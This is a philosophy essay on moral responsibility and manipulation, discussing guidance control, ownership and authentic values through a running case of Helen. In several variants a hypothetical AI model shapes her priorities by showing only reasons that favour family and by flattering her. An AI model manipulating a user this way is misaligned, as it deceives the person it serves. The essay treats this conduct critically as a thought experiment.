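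Everyday influences make it even harder to say when a person's own mechanism has been replaced. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, mentions people who behave badly after hearing that the home team lost, judge others more harshly because of a bad smell, or behave more generously after good news. Nobody thinks they have stopped acting from their own practical reasoning. If every passing outside influence replaced the mechanism, people would seldom act from their own. But then it is hard to see why a scientist who produced the same brief effect by radio would have replaced it. Pereboom thinks Fischer and Ravizza can generally escape the charge of drawing boundaries to get the verdicts they want, but would invite it if they treated the scientist's influence differently from the everyday ones.

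In variant C, each of the assistant's compliments to Helen was an ordinary influence, like good news. If one compliment doesn't change the mechanism, perhaps several hundred don't either, and her deliberation in the sixth month is the same mechanism as in the first. But the compliments may have changed it together even though no single one did, and intuition doesn't settle which is true.

Ishtiyaque Haji is more definite about what to hold fixed. According to the encyclopedia, he fixes the desire that directly moves the person and the person's evaluative scheme. A desire counts as the same in two scenarios if it has the same motivational base, meaning the positive and negative factors that give it its strength. Haji can therefore explain the case of Brown, the Plezu addict, without claiming, as Fischer and Ravizza do, that a second mechanism takes over. Brown's desire for the drug has such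 a strong base that it responds to too few reasons, such as the fear of immediate death, for him to be acting freely.

Haji's proposal also works well for Helen's refusal of the directorship. We hold fixed her wish to be at home and her new ranking, and ask what would have made her accept. The proposal works less well for asking whether she would give up the ranking itself, because it requires the ranking to stay fixed.

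Carl Ginet proposes another solution, which is to test the person instead of a mechanism. The test considers the person as he or she actually was at the time of the action, without any dispositions that an intervention would have produced. This still gives the right answer about Jones, since Black never altered his dispositions. Fischer calls the idea subtle and suggestive, but he expects the old difficulty to return, because one would need criteria for what counts as the agent as he actually was. Helen late at night in the fifth month, tired and wanting approval, may respond to far fewer reasons than Helen on a Saturday morning. Deciding whether tiredness belongs to "Helen as she actually was" is about as hard as deciding whether it belongs to her mechanism.

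Sartorio considers only the actual causes of an action and does without mechanisms more thoroughly. In *Replies to Critics*, Sartorio (2018) describes a careful driver on an ordinary road who responds to the road ahead and also, without thinking about it, to the absence of a fire engine with its siren on. Sartorio argues that this response is a fact about what is actually happening, not merely about what the driver would do if a fire engine came. Likewise, on this view, a person is sensitive to reasons when they act partly because a wide enough range of sufficient reasons to refrain is absent. Sartorio mainly objects that Fischer and Ravizza let facts about other scenarios matter even when those facts don't help determine what caused the action, and so lose Frankfurt's original insight.

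Sartorio's view depends on a contested theory of causes. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Causation and Free Will*, the book in which she develops the view, objects that the argument moves from "she would have acted differently if the reason had been there" to "its absence caused her action" without explaining what justifies the step. Sartorio replies to such doubts that if absences can't strictly be causes, something close to causation must play the same explanatory role, since the lack of a sprinkler plainly helps explain a fire in a way that the lack of a stuffed animal doesn't.

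Sartorio's approach has an odd consequence in variant B. Suppose Helen would have accepted the directorship if it had occurred to her that it would pay for her mother's care. The absence of that thought is then among the causes of her refusal, so it counts towards her being sensitive to reasons, even though the assistant's selection kept her from having the thought.

### Helen alone, or Helen with the assistant

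Most evenings for six months, Helen talked through her thinking with the assistant. The process that produced her new ranking has two natural descriptions. On the narrow description, it was Helen's own deliberation, and the assistant's messages were among the things she considered, like a newspaper or a friend's letter. On the wide description, it was the whole exchange, including how the assistant chose what to write.

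The choice of description determines what may vary in the test scenarios. Suppose that in variant B the cost of Helen's mother's care rises enough to be a sufficient reason on its own to take the directorship. On the narrow description the assistant's habits don't have to stay fixed, so in some scenarios the assistant, or someone else, brings up the cost. Helen recognizes this reason at once, takes the job, and passes. On the wide description the assistant still shows her only what favours family, so she never weighs the cost unless she thinks of it herself or hears about it from her sister. Helen and the assistant together miss most of the reasons that favour her career, so they may well fail.

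In variant A the assistant presents both sides, and Helen passes the test on either description. In variant C she fails on the wide description, because the assistant rewards warm talk about home regardless of the reasons for or against it. On the narrow description, it is debatable whether her fatigue is part of the deliberation.

The wide description can also count in a person's favour. Suppose Helen is forgetful in the evenings and would never have thought of her mother's care, but an even-handed assistant reliably reminds her of such things. She might then pass the test with the assistant and fail without it, so her control over her life would depend partly on whether she still subscribed to it.

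Frankfurt's case of Jones gives some support to the wide description, because the assistant, unlike Black, did something every evening. But that only shows that the assistant was a cause of the change, and a cause, such as bad news about the home team, need not be part of the mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza's intuitive contrast favours the narrow description, since Helen has to read and understand a message before it can influence her, whereas Judith's desire arrived without her understanding anything.

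The answer probably depends on how Helen uses the assistant. If she asks it what she is overlooking and then considers only the items it lists, the assistant searches for reasons and she only weighs them. In that case, if recognising reasons includes thinking of them unprompted, a narrow description that leaves out the assistant omits part of how she decided. If she chats with the assistant but does her thinking afterwards on a long walk, the narrow description seems right.

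Helen has long regarded her deliberation as her own, but in variant B she doesn't know that the assistant is selecting what she sees, so it would be strange to say that she has accepted that selection as part of how she decides. On the wide description, she might therefore have two excuses, because the process responds poorly to reasons and because part of it isn't hers. On the narrow description she has neither excuse, even though the same things happened over the six months.

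*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which applies guidance control to machines, describes excuses such as brain manipulation and potent drugs as cases in which a person's decisional mechanism is bypassed or not responsive enough to moral reasons. Neither condition quite fits variant B on the narrow description, because nothing bypassed Helen's reasoning and it responded well to what it had to work with. It makes sense to run the test on both the narrow and wide descriptions. If Helen passes on the narrow one and fails on the wide one, the problem is what the assistant supplied, not how she reasoned about it.

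### A chip that prevents weakness of will

The two parts of guidance control may not be enough even when a person knowingly accepts outside help. Ovenden argues this with the example of a chip designed to prevent akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. The person with the chip acts intentionally, through a process that responds suitably to reasons and that they have taken responsibility for. Yet intuitively, they do not guide the action.

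Helen might have such a chip. She has decided to leave the office at five, but she usually stays to answer one more email, so she has a chip fitted that takes over whenever she is about to give in and makes her do what she judges best. At five she wavers, the chip acts, and she picks up her coat. If a colleague had collapsed, she would have judged it best to stay and the chip would have kept her there, so the process responds to reasons, and does so better than she did before. She also knowingly chose the chip and accepts blame for what she does with it. Yet when her resolve failed, it seems that the chip made her leave.

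Ovenden concludes that taking responsibility for a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism doesn't suffice for guidance control, if guidance control means actually guiding what one does. Fischer and Ravizza could reject that assumption and treat "guidance control" as a technical term for whatever control responsibility requires. They could also trace Helen's responsibility for leaving on time to her choice of the chip. This second reply seems right about responsibility, but in making it they would concede that something was missing at five o'clock.

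They might instead say that the chip is a different mechanism, which isn't Helen's own. But she has accepted it more explicitly than most people accept their ordinary deliberation. If her acceptance doesn't make it hers, ownership must require something more, such as a suitable connection between the mechanism and her own efforts. An assistant that reminds Helen at five that she meant to go home doesn't raise this problem, because she still has to act on the reminder. An assistant that locked her out of her email would be more like the chip.

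### How people take responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza's account of ownership applies to people's view of themselves. Taking responsibility for a mechanism has three conditions:

- The person sees that his or her choices and actions have effects in the world.
- The person accepts being a fair target of praise, blame and similar responses for how he or she uses this power, at least in certain contexts.
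- The person holds both of these views on the basis of appropriate evidence.

The second condition draws on the philosopher Peter Strawson. He used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, gratitude and respect, which we direct at people because of how they treat us and others. Someone stung by a wasp may be angry, but doesn't resent the wasp the way they would resent a friend who lied.

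Fischer says that people typically acquire these views gradually, through moral education. When Helen was three, she pushed her brother off a swing. She saw that the push made him cry and that her parents were cross with her for it. Years of such episodes led her to see herself as someone whose choices make a difference and who has to answer for them, and gave her plenty of evidence for that view. *Killing and letting die*, which applies the theory to causing deaths, restates this as a requirement that conduct come from mechanisms the agent has taken responsibility for over time, rather than from ones produced by manipulation or outside intrusion.

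Helen took responsibility for a kind of mechanism, her ordinary deliberation, rather than for each act it would produce. Once she regarded acts that came from it as hers, she didn't have to separately accept the push, the next lie and the refusal of the directorship thirty-odd years later. This makes the theory workable, since hardly anyone stops before each decision to acknowledge the process behind it. It also means that a person can't escape responsibility for one shabby act by declining to own it afterwards.

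The gradual history explains why Fischer and Ravizza hold Fred, who has agoraphobia, responsible for staying at home but don't hold Judith responsible for hitting her friend. Both have strong but resistible urges that they did nothing to bring about. Fischer and Ravizza say we can assume that Fred's phobia developed in a way that makes it plausible to call the resulting mechanism his, whereas Judith's desire came from a laboratory. They admit that the distinction is subtle and needs elaboration. Helen's change through flattery in variant C is gradual, like Fred's, but it comes from outside her, like Judith's.

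People can fail the first condition while being right about their situation. Fischer and Ravizza describe an addict who knows he can't resist his craving and takes the drug because he sees no point in fighting it, and a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. Both have become passive, the addict towards his conduct and the sailor towards the course of his boat. Their actions lack what Fischer and Ravizza call self-engagement, and if they didn't cause their predicaments, it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what follows.

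### The man who stopped believing in responsibility

Alfred Mele challenges the second condition with the example of Phil, a philosopher who becomes a committed hard determinist. Phil now thinks that determinism is true and that nobody is therefore truly responsible, though he regards moral responsibility as a very useful myth. He still cares about pleasure, pain and well-being, other people's as well as his own, and he acts accordingly. But he no longer considers himself a fair target of blame, so he fails the second condition and, on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, is no longer morally responsible for what he does.

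At first they accepted this. They doubted that Phil could really go on resenting or respecting anyone, rather than just acting as if he did, while sincerely believing that such attitudes were unjustified all things considered. They also likened him to the addict and the sailor because he doesn't see what he does as an exercise of freedom. They conceded that it was hard to argue that the reactive attitudes respond only to people who see themselves in the right way, but noted that Galen Strawson shares the intuition that we are free partly because we see ourselves as free.

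The comparison with the addict isn't convincing, because the addict thinks his decisions make no difference, while Phil takes trouble over his because he thinks they make a great deal of difference. Phil rejects only a claim about what people deserve. If he borrowed Helen's car and wrecked it through carelessness, she would be unlikely to drop her complaint when she learned about his reading.

Mele also asks about an isolated community of beings without emotions. They feel no resentment or gratitude, so they don't see themselves as fair targets of either, but they might still care about others' welfare and have beliefs about what they morally ought to do. Fischer and Ravizza answer that it depends on what responsibility is. If it is like having a moral ledger, then to be responsible is to be open to judgements of right and wrong. The second condition would then require only that the person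 accept being open to such judgements, which an emotionless being could do. This helps with Mele's community but probably not with every version of Phil, since some sceptics reject those judgements too.

Andrew Eshleman's objection concerns people who have less excuse than Phil. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people are often guilty precisely because they fail to see themselves as the source of moral harm. For example, a man might hurt people all his life and always think of the damage as something that just happens around him. Most of us would count this attitude against him, but if being responsible requires taking responsibility, the attitude means he isn't responsible for the harm.

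Eshleman's objection has less force in a case like Helen's. Suppose that in variant A she tells the colleagues whose project she abandoned that the assistant changed her and that they shouldn't blame her. She took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation long ago, and one evasive remark doesn't undo that. The objection applies to people who never came to regard themselves as answerable or who have completely given up that view, including some of the people we would least like to excuse.

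By 2006 Fischer was willing to consider dropping the second condition, a change Ginet had suggested independently. A person would then take responsibility just by seeing, on good evidence, that his or her choices have effects. Phil would pass, while the addict and the sailor would still fail. Fischer thinks the change would also answer Eshleman. He grants that this would no longer be what people ordinarily mean by "taking responsibility", but he doesn't mind treating it as a technical notion.

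This repair is sensible, but it makes ownership very easy to achieve. Nearly every adult knows that choices have effects. In variant D, Helen knows it on the first morning after the intervention, when she turns down the directorship and sees her employer offer it to someone else. Ownership can therefore no longer distinguish variant D from variant A through anything unusual in Helen's view of herself. It can do so only through the claim that her deliberation is now a different mechanism, one that her old view of herself doesn't cover.

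### Manipulators who supply the acceptance too

Several critics think that the ownership requirement fails even with all three conditions in place. The encyclopedia lists Eleonore Stump, David Zimmerman, Mele, McKenna and Derk Pereboom among those who have raised versions of the worry, and it can be set out in steps:

1. A person owns a mechanism by holding certain views about himself or herself on appropriate evidence.
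2. Other people can cause someone to hold such views.
3. So a manipulator could install a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism and also cause the person to take responsibility for it.
4. The person would then meet every condition for guidance control.
5. Intuitively, though, someone whom a manipulator has set up in this way isn't responsible for the resulting conduct.

If the steps hold, guidance control doesn't give a person enough control to be responsible. Pereboom uses this point to strengthen his argument from four cases of manipulation, which is meant to show that causal determination rules out responsibility.

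The third condition looks like the natural defence against manipulation, and it does handle crude cases. If a manipulator simply plants the belief "I am a fair target of blame" in someone, the person doesn't hold it on the basis of evidence, so the conditions aren't met and step 3 fails. But a more patient manipulator could use other methods.

The simplest method is to draw the person's attention to real evidence. After the operation, someone could persuade Judith to notice that her fists hurt people and that those people are angry with her. Her belief that her choices have effects would then be true and rest on excellent evidence. She would have reached it much as children do when their parents say "look what you did", so if the condition excluded this, it would also exclude moral education.

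Alternatively, the manipulator could create the belief directly and connect it with evidence the person already has. Whether this is possible depends on what it takes for a belief to rest on evidence. One plausible requirement is that the person would give up the belief if the evidence turned out to be bad. The manipulator would then have to install a readiness to give up the belief along with the belief itself. This is harder, but someone who can install a whole deliberative mechanism can presumably do it.

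Fischer and Ravizza could reply that evidence supplied through a manipulator's scheme isn't "appropriate". According to the encyclopedia, they hold that people must not arrive at these beliefs through deception, brainwashing or trickery. But if "appropriate" means "free of manipulation", the condition assumes the distinction that the theory was supposed to help explain. If it means that the belief fits the evidence well, a careful manipulator can meet the condition. So the third condition excludes clumsy and dishonest versions of step 3, but not all versions.

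Pereboom reports that Fischer and Ravizza accept that step 3 is possible, since they acknowledge that someone can be manipulated into meeting the ownership conditions. They can keep their theory by rejecting step 5, at least in some cases, and holding that a person is responsible even if others set them up to deliberate well and take responsibility. Fischer softens this verdict by separating responsibility from blame, as he did with Fred.

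An AI assistant could bring about the acceptance without surgery. In variant C, it might end every conversation by telling Helen that the decision is entirely hers and that she should be proud of it. She agrees, and she is right that her choices have effects, since somebody else gets the job when she turns it down. None of the three conditions reveals what went wrong, because they concern the effects of her choices and whether she can fairly be held accountable for them, while the assistant influenced what went into those choices.

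### What Helen has not accepted

Fischer and Ravizza sometimes treat a change of values as a change of mechanism. In their example, a surgeon secretly implants a whole structure of preferences opposed to abortion in Mary, a strong supporter of abortion rights. The new structure responds to reasons, so she would change her mind if she recognised good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza say that she isn't responsible for acting on it, because she hasn't yet taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces her behaviour. She could do so later, perhaps soon after the operation, for instance by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result.

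This would give the expected verdict on Helen in variant D, at least for a while. But in variant A she also deliberates with a new ranking of family and career, and nobody thinks she needs to take responsibility again before she can answer for turning down the directorship. If every new value created a new mechanism, people would lose ownership of their deliberation whenever they changed their minds about something important. So Mary's mechanism must be a different one because of how she got the new value, not because of the value itself. Fischer and Ravizza's theory leaves that distinction to intuitions about which mechanisms are natural kinds of thing.

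David Zimmerman argues that a theory that takes history seriously should include a substantive condition on how people's values were formed. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) is not inclined to add one. For him, responsibility depends on how we play the cards that life deals us, and we don't need to have made the cards or to own the factory. He does think that the origin of people's values matters to whether they are blameworthy. His example is someone who kills a brutally abusive spouse under heavy pressure but not compulsion. He suggests that this person may do wrong and be responsible for it but not deserve blame, though he knows the example is contentious.

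He allows that he may be wrong about this. If so, he suggests, a theory like his could use the distinction between indoctrination and moral education or persuasion, and leave its analysis for later work. Haji already has a separate condition that a person's evaluative scheme must be authentic.

Fischer's position is reasonable as an account of what people are answerable for doing, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a value is theirs. By her early twenties Helen regarded ordinary deliberation as her own, with good reason, and thereby accepted that people could hold her to account for whatever she did as a result of it. But she could not have accepted in advance every value it might one day contain, because she did not know what those values would be or who would influence them.

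## Applying the test to values instead of actions

Fischer and Ravizza designed their theory for actions, such as the email Helen sent to decline the directorship after thinking it over. Anyone who applies it to the value behind the email, putting her family first, has to adjust it, because people can't adopt a value just by deciding to. Helen didn't start putting her family first on a particular day, and most people couldn't say when they began to care about the things they care about.

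### From actions to traits, and from traits to values

Fischer counts it in the theory's favour that it explains character traits and emotions with the same concepts it uses for actions, or natural extensions of them. But he and Ravizza discuss traits only briefly. Schlee (2024), in *Responsibility for Character Traits*, quotes a passage about a child who acquires pious tendencies while growing up in an orthodox religious home. The child has little say in this, but an adolescent or young adult may be able to reflect critically on the tendencies and so have some control over whether to keep them. People can therefore have guidance control over keeping a trait even if they had none over acquiring it.

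Schlee thinks the theory works well enough for indirect responsibility, which people have for a trait because of the earlier actions that formed it. A woman who makes a point of telling the truth, knowing that this strengthens her honesty, is indirectly responsible for being honest. But Schlee finds the theory gives no answer about direct responsibility, which is responsibility for how people are now, however they got that way. People don't have a trait for a reason, even if they developed it for reasons, so reasons-responsiveness can't apply. Even indirect responsibility may be rare, because people often acquire traits without noticing.

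Indirect responsibility depends on tracing. According to *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2018), Fischer and Ravizza say that tracing makes their theory genuinely historical. How far back it can reach is disputed. Manuel Vargas describes people who seem blameworthy because of something earlier, although there is no suitable earlier moment (Shabo discusses his examples in *More Trouble with Tracing*, 2014). Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that there is one if we describe the later conduct in the right way. Helen's old value shows why the description matters. When she joined an ambitious firm at 24, her child wasn't born yet, so she couldn't have foreseen missing the school play, but she might have foreseen that the firm would make her care more about getting ahead.

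Schlee's point about direct responsibility is less of a problem for values. It makes sense to ask Helen why she puts her family first, and she would probably be troubled if she had no good answer, whereas it makes little sense to ask a shy man for his reasons for being shy, as opposed to the causes. In this respect a value is more like a belief than a habit, so it can be tested directly. The original test scenarios contain a sufficient reason to act differently. To test a value, we use scenarios that contain a sufficient reason to revise it, and ask whether the person would recognise that reason and revise the value.

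Revising a value takes longer than changing an action. Helen can put down her laptop as soon as there is reason to, but she might need weeks to stop caring so much about her work, so a scenario has to cover a stretch of time. Motivation can also remain after the belief that something is good has gone, as when someone who has lost her faith still feels uneasy about working on a Sunday. Reacting to a reason against a value therefore means that one's motives change to match one's judgement, at least eventually.

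The largest adjustment is to the mechanism being tested. For an action, this is usually just the process that produced it. A value also has a process that keeps it in place, and one process can respond to reasons well while the other responds badly.

### Two questions and four combinations

Saying that Helen responds to reasons can therefore mean two things. Responsiveness of the change means that her shift from the old value to the new one was a response to reasons, so she would have kept putting her career first if the considerations had clearly favoured it. Responsiveness of the result means that she would revise her new value if someone gave her good reasons to.

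Other philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009) builds on Mele's distinction between developing an attitude autonomously and possessing it autonomously. In Mele's example, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to become addicted to heroin so she can study the experience directly. She later judges that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire, but she can't. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Miller points out in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History* that McKenna and Angela Smith also separate responsibility for acquiring an attitude from responsibility for having it.

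The two questions give four combinations:

| | The person would now revise the value for good reasons | The person would not |
|---|---|---|
| **The change was a response to reasons** | Variant A: Helen weighed both sides, and would think again if her family came to need her salary more than her time. | A religious reformer reached his views by studying scripture, but could not take in proof that the key passages were forgeries. |
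| **The change was not a response to reasons** | Variant C: flattery and fatigue changed Helen, but she would still think again for good reasons. | Jason, a charity worker, wakes up despising the needy after neuroscientists have altered his brain, and no reason can move him. |

Variant C is in the right cell only if Helen could still take the case for her career seriously after the flattery. If she couldn't, she belongs with Jason. Variant D goes in the same cell as C, since the intervention didn't impair her ability to reason. Variant B is hard to place in either row because Helen responded to real reasons, but the assistant withheld the ones that might have kept her values from changing.

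### Values that a person cannot give up

The reformer is Weimer's variation on Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other than stand by his convictions. Few people conclude from this that his convictions weren't his own. Mele calls a value "unsheddable" during a period if the person is practically unable to get rid of it or greatly weaken it then. The person's psychology rules out deliberately creating the conditions for losing the value, and those conditions won't arise in any other way. A devoted father's love for his children may be unsheddable in this sense, but it would be perverse to call it foreign to him.

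Weimer agrees that unsheddable values can be autonomous, but changes the stories. In the new versions, Luther receives reliable evidence on the evening before his hearing that a rebellious translator inserted the crucial passages into the Bible a generation earlier. The CIA convinces the father that it will make sure his children flourish if he gets rid of his love for them, and will destroy their lives if he doesn't. If Luther couldn't take in the evidence, or if the father couldn't see that his love was itself a reason to try to lose it, Weimer would doubt that they still controlled their values.

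An unsheddable value can still be responsive to reasons. Luther may be unable to abandon his convictions this week because nothing that happens this week is a good reason to. He could still abandon them if the forgery came to light, whereas the reformer in the table would keep his even then.

Weimer argues that a person has control over a value only if she can recognise when she should give it up and can act on that recognition. Alice lacks the second ability. Weimer imagines another addict, who has exceptional willpower and access to treatment, and so could easily act on a decision to stop. But she is so preoccupied with the drug that she never considers stopping, and she couldn't think about it rationally if she tried. Alice's failure is one of reactivity and the second addict's is one of receptivity, both applied to keeping an attitude instead of performing an action.

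### Answering for what one judges

On Angela Smith's "rational relations" view, people are responsible for an attitude, and can appropriately be asked to justify it, if it reflects their evaluative judgements at the time. Smith uses "evaluative judgements" to mean tendencies to regard things as having value, whether or not the person has put them into words. Schlee recounts Smith's example of forgetting a friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but if you think someone matters, you should tend to notice what matters to them, so forgetting is some indication that you don't think your friend matters.

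This suits values well, since it doesn't require Helen ever to have chosen hers. Smith does require that an attitude be open in principle to revision through the person's own reflection. According to Miller, who checked this with Smith, this means that if a person judged that there was sufficient reason to give up a value, she would lose it because of that judgment. That is weaker than requiring the resulting value to be responsive to reasons, which is what Smith's condition sounds like. Miller's example is Kate, who believes so firmly that it is good to help people in need that no amount of reflection would lead her to see a sufficient reason to stop. Kate still meets the condition, because it concerns only what would happen if she did see one.

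In the terms used for actions, Smith requires a kind of reactivity but no receptivity. Someone in the right-hand column can therefore be answerable if they fail only in seeing reasons, not in responding to them. That seems right about Kate, whose kindness is surely hers. It is harder to accept about the reformer, who would keep his convictions even if they were found to rest on forgeries, although he too might give them up if he could grasp this.

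Smith's treatment of manipulation also depends on connections between attitudes. If a mad scientist implanted an attitude in someone, it would be detached from her own assessment of things, so asking her to defend it would be inappropriate. If the intervention in variant D had only given Helen a pang of homesickness whenever she opened her laptop, she could reasonably say that the pang had nothing to do with what she thinks. But the intervention gave her a new judgement about what matters more, and that judgement now guides her feelings and plans.

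Miller develops Jason's case to exploit this gap. Jason has devoted his life to charity. Overnight, neuroscientists implant a coherent set of values built around the judgement that the world would be better without weak people. They erase every value that would conflict with the new ones, but leave his memories alone. In the morning Jason is surprised, and supposes that he must finally have seen the truth. His contempt for weak people reflects his judgements, coheres with his other attitudes, and would disappear if he saw sufficient reason against it, so he is answerable for it under Smith's conditions. But the scientists have made sure that for a year he won't see any reason against it as sufficient. Miller thinks it would be wrong to resent Jason for his contempt, and concludes that a person can be answerable for a bad value without being blameworthy for it.

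Smith could reply, as Frankfurt does about such cases, that Jason is blameworthy. McKenna is undecided but gives this reply some support by suggesting that one can hold Jason responsible for having the value while denying that he is responsible for acquiring it. One can also add that the scientists seriously wronged him. Either way, Smith's view identifies a feature Helen has in all four variants, which is that a colleague may ask her why she puts her family first. "The assistant made me" would explain how she came to do so but would not answer the question.

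### When the origin counts against the owner

For Mele, an attitude's origin matters only in combination with whether the person can shed it. As Weimer sets out the view, a person doesn't authentically possess an attitude if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise values rationally, and the bypassing left them practically unable to shed it. Both conditions are necessary, so Luther's convictions count as his own even though he can't shed them.

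Mele's condition therefore disqualifies Jason, but not Helen in variant D if she could get rid of her new value. Variant C may not involve bypassing. For six months Helen read what the assistant wrote and could have noticed the pattern in its praise. The assistant exploited her judgement and wore it down, which is bad, but it still had to engage her judgement. Miller's own, similar proposal excuses people only if an influence bypassed their rational capacities *completely* and the value has been unsheddable ever since.

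Mele also allows exceptions. The bypassing doesn't count against ownership if the person arranged it, as Helen might have done by paying for the intervention. It also doesn't count if the person has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support identifying with the new attitude, unless those other attitudes are themselves unsheddable results of unwanted bypassing. This second exception could apply to Helen, who has always valued her family. But it's debatable whether her old love for them supported putting them first, since she used to think, on reflection, that her career should come first.

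Ishtiyaque Haji is more demanding about where values come from. He holds that responsibility requires acting from an authentic evaluative scheme, which is roughly a person's long-term goals, ways of deliberating and standards for judging reasons, together with the motivation to follow them. Once a person has such a scheme, changes to it are authentic if they come about through the person's own capacity to evaluate, but not if someone instils them in a way that bypasses that capacity. Helen's scheme changed authentically in variant A but not in variant D, where being able to shed the new value doesn't alter how she got it. Haji and Mele can therefore disagree about her on the first morning, even though both think that history matters.

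### A value that arrived without reasons

The answers to the two questions differ most in variants C and D, where Helen didn't get her value by responding to reasons but would now give it up for good ones. The strongest case for ownership is Athena, an imaginary being in Mele's *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025). Athena magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She has no past, so none of her values can be a response to reasons, but she can shed any of them at will. Mele sees no reason why she couldn't possess them autonomously from the first moment, if such a being is possible.

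Unlike Athena, Helen can't drop a value at will, and the intervention removed a value she already had. On the first morning of variant D, she has had no chance to do anything about the new value, so it would be premature to call it hers just because she would eventually revise it if she had good reason to.

Suppose a year passes and Helen still puts her family first. Smith and T. M. Scanlon both suggest that time can matter. If a person could have rejected an implanted attitude in the light of her other commitments and still has it, she may have allowed it to become part of her. But time alone isn't enough, as Miller shows with a version of Jason's case in which his values are unsheddable for fifteen years. If Jason wasn't blameworthy for them at the start, it is hard to see what the years add, because he never had a chance to reject them. Helen does have that chance, but she may never have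 considered whether to reject her value. If she spent the year going from school run to supper without thinking about her priorities, we can conclude only that nothing disturbed the value.

Richard Arneson suggests a moderate standard. Autonomous people don't have to keep re-examining their lives, but they must remain disposed to review their plans if disturbing or unexpected evidence indicates that they should. They can decide for themselves how much evidence should trigger a review, provided they would reconsider that decision if something called it into question. For example, Alice might resolve to rethink her experiment only if her husband asks her to, but she should reconsider that resolution if she learns that he has become an addict himself. Weimer prefers to leave out the personal trigger and ask directly whether the evidence calls for a review.

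Weimer's version fits Helen better. She might have resolved to reconsider only if her children complained, and they are delighted. But whatever she resolved, she should reconsider if she learns that the assistant praised her for warm talk about home regardless of the circumstances, or that someone had altered her brain. A person who dismissed such news would show poor responsiveness of the result.

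If she never finds out, she can offer only readiness, which is probably enough to make her answerable for keeping the value but seems too little to make her its author, even in a modest sense. To be its author, she needs to have done some thinking that could have gone against the value. A review in which she pictures her children's faces and feels sure she is right would have turned out the same way whether or not she was right. A more serious review would consider the strongest reasons on the other side, such as her mother's care and how much she used to love the work, along with the facts about how her priorities changed. The smaller the part reasons played in her coming to hold the value, the more of this thinking she has to do.

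The standards Helen uses to judge her new ranking also matter. Jason can reflect as long as he likes, but he always ends up endorsing his contempt, because every standard he might use against it came from the neuroscientists or agrees with what they implanted. Similarly, Mele's recent condition for excusing manipulated people can excuse someone who was able to act differently, if that ability depended only on values that came from the manipulation and were radically unlike the ones it erased. In variant D, Helen can assess her new ranking much better than Jason can assess his contempt, because the intervention replaced only one of her values. She can still test the ranking against her loyalty to her mother, her pleasure in difficult engineering and her sense of what she owes her colleagues. It is less certain that she can do this in variant C, because six months of flattery may have altered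 several of these at once.

A year of living by a value also changes the reasons for and against it. Someone else has the directorship, Helen's skills are a little out of date, and her son has started telling her about school again and would take it badly if she went back to spending so much time at the office. She might conclude, correctly, that she now has good reason to put her family first, although she didn't have sufficient reason to start. This doesn't invalidate her review, because people always have to decide based on their current circumstances. Her conclusion supports keeping the value, but it doesn't prove that the change was justified.

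If Helen keeps the value after such a review, she is like someone who picks up a belief from gossip and later checks the records. The gossip was a poor source, but that person no longer relies on it. Similarly, Helen's scrutiny can let her hold the value for reasons she has weighed, though it can't turn the flattery or the intervention into a response to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's religious child could do the same if, as a young man, he thought about his piety and kept it.

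### What about upbringing?

The case of the religious child also suggests an objection to putting much weight on how a person acquired a value. Most people get their basic values at home, long before they can weigh reasons for them. A girl learns to be kind because her parents praise her when she shares and frown when she doesn't, which isn't so different from what the assistant did to Helen. If a value were a person's own only when they acquired it by responding to reasons, people would have to disown most of what they value, including many of the standards they use to judge everything else.

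This objection to that strict requirement seems decisive. It also affects the comparison between Helen's old value and her new one. Perhaps she put her career first because her father asked about her marks every evening at dinner and about little else. Then neither ranking began as a response to reasons, and we can't call the old one the authentic one just because it came first.

Those who think history matters can reply that they don't need the strict requirement. Mele distinguishes positive historical conditions, which require a certain kind of past, from negative ones, which require only that a person lack a certain kind. His own condition is negative, so an ordinary childhood satisfies it without any early episode of reasoning, as long as it doesn't leave the person stuck with values that bypassed his or her judgement. He criticises Fischer and Ravizza for the stronger requirement that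 people must have come to see themselves as responsible partly through the results of their past actions. He returns to Phil, the philosopher who doesn't believe in responsibility, and imagines that surgeons implant the opposite view overnight. In the morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that many readers would deny that Phil is responsible for helping just because his new view of himself came from surgery.

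Haji can't give quite the same answer for a small child, who has no evaluative scheme of her own through which to accept or reject her first values. He and Stefaan Cuypers instead hold that instilling a value is compatible with authenticity if it leaves the child able to become responsible for what she does. Some instilling is necessary for this, since a child without any values couldn't learn to deliberate. Teaching a girl to be kind easily passes this test, but teaching her that questioning her parents is wicked, and making her too frightened to try, may not. An attractive result is that what matters about an upbringing is largely whether it leaves people able to examine it later.

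But many adults never examine the values they learned at home. If Helen has to review her new value seriously before she counts as its author, it may seem unfair to demand less of a neighbour who has put family first since childhood and never wondered why. One could partly accept this objection and say that the neighbour isn't the author of her value either, only answerable for it and comfortable with it. The two cases also differ, because the neighbour has kept her value through years of job offers, quarrels and exposure to other people's ways of living, any of which might have changed her mind. On the morning after the intervention, Helen has not yet had any experiences that could test her new value in this way.

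An adult's position also differs from a child's. When Helen's parents taught her to share, she had no considered view about sharing for them to override. By the time she met the assistant, she had thought about her priorities and settled them. In variant D, someone replaced her conclusion without giving her a reason to change it. Even if she comes to hold the new conclusion for good reasons of her own, she may still have a complaint against whoever made the change.

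## People whose values were changed by manipulation

Philosophers usually study complaints like Helen's with more extreme stories. In the best known, by Alfred Mele, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, while her colleague Beth cares more about other things and gets less done. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists, who work out that Ann's unusual ranking of values explains her productivity. He also hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same ranking overnight and erase every competing value. Beth now devotes herself to philosophy and, on reflection, approves of her life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

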